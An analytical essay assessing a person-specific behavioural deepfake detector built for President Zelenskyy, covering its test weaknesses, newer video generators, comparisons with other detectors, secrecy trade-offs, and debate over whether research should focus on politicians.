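The split probably also makes the table's detection rates for fakes higher than they would be in real use at the stated settings. If new speeches score lower than near-copies, accepting 99.9% of the new speeches requires a lower threshold, which risks letting more fakes through. This objection does not apply to the poor results for the arms or voice alone, because a fairer test would be unlikely to improve them.

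The perfect scores could also mean that the classifier recognised only close copies of its training footage. Such a classifier would accept nearly every real test segment and reject everyone else, which is the pattern in the bottom row of the table. Adding correlations makes this easier by giving unrelated footage more ways to differ from the training set. More correlations always helped in the Zelenskyy tests, whereas in 2019, with a stricter split, the Obama model's accuracy slowly declined once it used more than 30. The comparison is only a hint, because the 2019 team added the best correlations first, while the later tests used randomly chosen ones.

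Boháček and Farid could use footage they already have to test the model on unfamiliar speeches and settings. They could withhold whole speeches from training, or train on three of the four settings and test on the fourth. Such a test matters because the Obama model performed much worse on unfamiliar interviews. The existing tests show that the Zelenskyy model can separate one body of his footage from videos of many other people and from four fakes, but until someone runs the further test, we don't know how often it would reject a new, real address.

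### Conditions that the tests did not cover

The decoys differ from the Zelenskyy footage in more than the speaker. Zelenskyy mostly addresses the public in Ukrainian, while four of the seven leaders normally speak English, Merkel speaks German and Putin Russian. The leaders' footage also comes from interviews recorded with different cameras and microphones. Different languages need different mouth movements, so the model may have learned partly to recognise Ukrainian, or the president's recording equipment. The voice-only results are mildly reassuring, because they caught only a fifth of the leaders' segments and should have caught more if the difference in language or microphone were obvious in the sound. A better set of decoys would show other Ukrainian officials speaking at the same lectern.

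Boháček and Farid write that their approach could protect any world leader with enough authentic video, but they tested it on only Zelenskyy. The 2019 results for five American politicians make the claim plausible for the face, but the full model, which also uses arm movements and voice, has not been tested on anyone else.

The claim that the method withstands laundering also depends on the earlier work, which found that recompression barely affected the face-only model of Obama. The Zelenskyy paper reports no such test for the arms and voice. The model rejected all of the surrender video, which had already spread online, but this is weak evidence because poor quality alone could push a video outside the region the model accepts. A more useful test would be to run the model on a genuine address that several people had forwarded on Telegram, since the model will classify it as fake if compression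 disturbs the tracking enough.

No one tried to defeat the model on purpose, either. Boháček and Farid argue that such an attack was unlikely at the time because synthesis software produced only one or a few frames at a time, so it could not account for patterns that last 10 seconds. They planned to keep the classifier from the public to slow attackers down, and to share it with reputable news organisations, government agencies and, on request, forensics researchers. That precaution is sensible, but it makes the perfect scores harder for outsiders to check.

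## Whether the method can protect politicians today

Boháček and Farid expected their method to stay ahead of forgers because deepfake software in 2022 could produce only a few frames at a time and did not model anyone's mannerisms. In the preprint, they also reasoned that developers were concentrating on faces and voices, and that realistic hand gestures would be hard to synthesise. They therefore expected the combination of face and gestures to stay reliable "for at least a few years". Four years later, generators have improved on all of these points.

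### Generators that learn from the target

Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 generate longer, coherent scenes with synchronised speech and motion. A 10-second window therefore no longer gives the detector an automatic advantage. But a clip can stay coherent for 10 seconds and still show the wrong person's habits. According to Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, new video models separate a person's identity from the motion, so a forger can apply the same motion to different people. If the motion in a fake of Zelenskyy comes from somebody else, it should still differ from his habits in ways the Zelenskyy model could detect.

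Avatar software that learns from footage of the target is a more direct threat to the method. HeyGen Research's *Avatar V* (2026) describes a generator meant to make avatars "behaviorally recognizable". Earlier systems compressed a person's identity into a fixed-size summary, but Avatar V uses the entire reference video as it generates a new one. It copies the person's talking rhythm and fleeting expressions as well as the face, and a separate component models how the person moves. Boháček and Farid's premise that generators do not capture mannerisms no longer holds.

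Nobody seems to have published a test of the Zelenskyy model on such an avatar, and the result is hard to predict. An avatar might convince viewers by reproducing a few conspicuous habits and still get many of the 780 correlations wrong. But a generator that learns from video could pick up correlations that no one has named. The detector also ignores the size of each movement and tracks the arms only as far as the wrist, so a forger has less to get right.

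### Farid's doubts

Farid, now at Dartmouth College, has become more pessimistic. WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. Iowa Public Radio's summary of the interview, also titled *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), adds that fakes are evading tools he created. It is unclear which of his many tools he meant, so the remark is weak evidence about the Zelenskyy model.

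Farid also complains that the public may have made up its mind by the time he finishes an investigation. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* profile. The article reports that he has begun to fail his own perceptual tests but remains confident in his investigations.

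A model of one leader has an advantage in a crisis because the slow work of collecting footage and training is already done. Boháček and Farid don't report how long their software takes to check a new video, but it should be faster than a manual investigation. Someone would still have to publish the result and persuade people to believe it.

### How related detectors perform

The best recent evidence comes from *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), which compares three detectors that check whether a video shows a particular person: the team's own MOTIF and two older ones, POI-Forensics and ID-Reveal. The comparison does not include the Zelenskyy model.

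All three were trained on real videos of thousands of people and need only some reference videos of the person they protect. MOTIF fits a three-dimensional face model to every frame and records 150 numbers for the face's shape, expression and position. A neural network turns each 3-second stretch into a compact description, and a second network does the same for lip movements. MOTIF then measures how closely these descriptions match those from the reference videos.

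One of the four test collections was DeepSpeak, which Barrington, Boháček and Farid built. It contains real and fake videos of people talking and gesturing in front of webcams, according to *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025). The table shows the AUC on DeepSpeak for each detector, including LipForensics, a general detector trained on both real and fake videos. In the table, reenactment includes avatars.

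| Detector | Face-swap | Reenactment | Lip-sync | All fakes | All fakes, heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POI-Forensics | 94.9% | 65.1% | 43.4% | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| ID-Reveal | 93.9% | 72.2% | 64.4% | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| MOTIF | 99.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 78.0% |
| LipForensics | 84.1% | 93.7% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 59.1% |

All three person-specific detectors handle face-swaps well, but the older two struggle with reenactment. POI-Forensics does worse than chance on lip-sync fakes, although Affatato and colleagues tested it without the audio it normally analyses alongside the video. On clean video, the general detector beats all three overall.

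Compression reverses the ranking of the two kinds of detector. Across the four collections, heavy compression of the kind that video-sharing platforms apply lowered the AUC of the person-specific detectors by an average of 1.1 to 4.6 points, and that of four general detectors by an average of 24.6 points. This supports Boháček and Farid's claim that identity-based detection resists laundering, but the averages overstate that resistance. POI-Forensics lost little on lip-sync fakes because it already detected them poorly without compression. On DeepSpeak, MOTIF's AUC barely changed for face-swaps but fell from 87.3% to 71.5% for lip-sync fakes and from 88.0% to 76.5% for reenactment. A forger with good software would be most likely to choose one of those last two types to fake a speech.

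Another result casts doubt on the idea that behaviour reveals a fake. Affatato and colleagues' main network averaged 90.4% over three collections when given only the numbers for face shape, against 90.6% when expression and head position were included. Tracking all the numbers over time, instead of averaging them over the clip, added only 1.6 points. The team suspects that the shape numbers also capture some expression, because the software fits each frame separately. Even so, detectors presented as analysing behaviour may depend heavily on what a face looks like, which a good generator can copy. The Zelenskyy model is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses correlations, which ignore the average position of each feature.

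The comparison covers only the face, but the Zelenskyy model worked best when it combined face, arms and voice. It would be hard to test that combination with DeepSpeak, because Boháček and Farid say that their model needs at least 8 hours of video of one person. DeepSpeak's first version has 21.2 hours of real video of 219 people, less than six minutes each on average.

### The cost of one model per person

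Norman and Farid cite that requirement as their reason for taking a different approach in 2025. They write that a method that needs a custom model for every individual is "unlikely to scale". Their alternative needs no reference footage of the person. Face-recognition software converts the face in each frame into 512 numbers, and the detector uses them to measure how similar the frames are. A real face varies by a normal amount over a few minutes of talking. In a deepfake, the variation tends to be too large, because deepfake software maps one face onto another imperfectly, or too small, because it fails to capture complex expressions.

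The detector was right 96.6% of the time on face-swaps of the kind it had trained on. When Norman and Farid reduced the bitrate to three quarters of the original, accuracy fell to 71.6%, and at one quarter it fell to 66.2%. On another collection of deepfakes, accuracy was 48.3%, no better than guessing. Retraining on examples of the new material raised accuracy to about 95% on the lower-bitrate videos and 99% on the other collection, but a newsroom facing a new fake may not have such examples. The detector can check anyone, but it is vulnerable to laundering and unfamiliar fakes, which Boháček and Farid had hoped to avoid.

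Farid's company, GetReal, also looks for flaws in the forgery. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he describes searching for traces that many generators leave and that survive recompression and resizing. This makes sense for a company whose customers want to check whoever joins a video call. The approach doesn't rule out separate models for a few dozen heads of government, since there is plenty of footage of them.

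### What secrecy protects

Boháček and Farid withheld the trained classifier from the public because an adversary could use it to judge how realistic a fake was. If the classifier caught 99% of the videos that a generator produced, a forger who made 100 versions would have a 63% chance that at least one would pass (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), assuming the versions succeeded or failed independently. Access to the classifier would let the forger find that version and publish it, whereas a version picked without it would have a 1% chance of passing.

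A determined forger could build a substitute for the secret detector, because the method is public, Zelenskyy's speeches are online, and the programs that track the face and body are free. Boháček and Farid also planned to release their training videos. A fake that passes the substitute would not necessarily pass the original, but its chances should be better than 1%. Secrecy therefore protects well against amateurs, but much less against the intelligence service of a country at war.

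Restricting access to the Zelenskyy model also makes the method harder to evaluate. Affatato and colleagues chose their comparison detectors from those that were publicly available, which excluded this model. Researchers can request it, but no independent evaluation seems to have appeared, nor any account of a news organisation or government using it on a suspect video. An agency might have used it and had good reason not to say so, but outsiders can't judge the method from undisclosed results.

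Public trust is harder still, because a newspaper would have to tell readers that a program they cannot inspect had rejected a video. Farid holds his own court testimony to a stricter standard, saying in Scientific American that he never tells a jury something is fake "because the computer told me so" and instead shows them the artifact he found. A score based on 780 correlations is hard to present that way, although an analyst could point to particular habits that were missing. A sensible compromise would be for an independent laboratory to test the classifier in confidence, on new speeches and new fakes, and publish the error rates.

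### Vindicating a real video

Deepfakes also help people who want to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Boháček and Farid cite the baseless claim in 2022 that video addresses by President Biden were deepfakes meant to hide his death or incapacity.

A model of authentic behaviour looks well suited to answering such claims, because it can report that a video matches the person's habits. How much that should change a reasonable person's mind depends on how often fakes match too:

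odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of real videos accepted / share of fakes accepted)

If a viewer thinks a video is equally likely to be real or fake, and the model accepts nearly all real videos but only 1% of fakes, a pass raises the probability that the video is real to 99%. If the model instead accepts 53% of fakes, a pass raises the probability to only 65%. The four fakes in the Zelenskyy tests are too few to rule out either rate, so a pass from the existing model is much weaker evidence than its perfect score implies.

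Wrongly rejecting a genuine video could do real damage, because people who had called it fake could then cite an expert system. Farid told Scientific American that the hardest part of detection is keeping such false alarms rare. He compared a system that raises too many to car alarms, which people ignore.

For official addresses, there is a better remedy. Lyu recommends provenance systems, in which the producer of a video attaches a cryptographic signature. A president's office that signed its videos could show that a file came from the office and that nobody had altered it since, without any judgment about mannerisms. (The signature would not show that the office itself was honest, so it might not satisfy people who believe that aides are hiding a president's death.)

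Signatures don't help with a leaked recording that a politician wants to disown, because nobody with the authority to sign it would do so. A behavioural model could in principle help here. But politicians behave differently at a private dinner than at a lectern, and the 2019 Obama model performed much worse in an unfamiliar setting. If the same happened with a leaked video, the model might wrongly classify it as fake, which would support the politician's false denial.

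### Are politicians the right people to protect?

Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto thinks researchers have devoted too much effort to public figures. In *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that dealt with a specific threat, 276 (71.0%) concerned face-swap or talking-head video of public figures. Another 111 concerned audio, mostly prepared recordings rather than live calls. Only one paper was mainly about intimate imagery that people make of their peers.

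Most of the harm Raza documents is outside politics. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 affected more than 500 schools. Criminals use cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble or as company executives. There is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the result of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes that did appear, without using detection software.

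The 71% probably overstates the attention to politicians. Raza puts all talking-head research in the same category, while acknowledging that the technique can target private people. Raza also sorted the papers with keyword rules that no one checked against a hand-labelled sample. The imbalance is so large that fixing these problems is unlikely to reverse it. Farid's priorities seem similar in the Scientific American interview. When asked about the biggest current harms, he began with intimate imagery and mentioned voice fraud before disinformation campaigns.

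Raza thinks the strongest objection is that a political catastrophe may still come, perhaps in the 2028 American election. Raza accepts this and does not want the research to stop, but thinks additional effort would prevent more harm if it went to neglected problems.

The case for protecting leaders is stronger in war than in elections. A false order to surrender could get people killed within hours, before journalists finish checking it, and the forger may be a hostile state with ample resources. Boháček and Farid wrote in the preprint that their model did not address the broader problem of deepfakes but gave some protection to "arguably the most important Ukrainian voice at this time of war".

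Such protection also takes few resources, since two people built the Zelenskyy model from free software and public video. Raza points out that victims of intimate imagery mainly need platforms to act and a workable way to get help, so shelving the protection of leaders would do little for them. Researchers could therefore build models of a few wartime leaders and still move most research elsewhere, as Raza argues they should. The case for these models would be stronger with an example of a fake that a model had exposed and a prompt denial had not.

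### Fakes outside the model's reach

The political fakes that may have mattered most were audio. Raza singles out a recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka that circulated in September 2023, during the media silence before an election. Fact-checkers flagged it based on its context. A robocall to New Hampshire voters used a clone of Biden's voice. The Zelenskyy model could help little in such cases because its voice-only version was poor at establishing identity.

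The model fails on recut footage, because the face, arms and voice may all be genuine. The callers who posed as Vitali Klitschko probably used such footage. The model also fails when someone reposts an authentic speech with a false date or a misleading translation.

Much wartime footage shows no leader. In February 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026), a Czech translation of the *New York Times* profile, describes how Farid examined footage of the strike. He was almost sure it was fake, but then noticed that the shadows were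 consistent, the camera shook as a phone would, and the sound of the explosion arrived with the right delay. More than a million people had already seen the video.

Farid told Scientific American that someone had cloned his voice and phoned a lawyer about a sensitive case the two were working on. The call appeared to come from Farid's number. The lawyer became suspicious and called Farid back to ask whether it had been him. They used a code word for the rest of the case.
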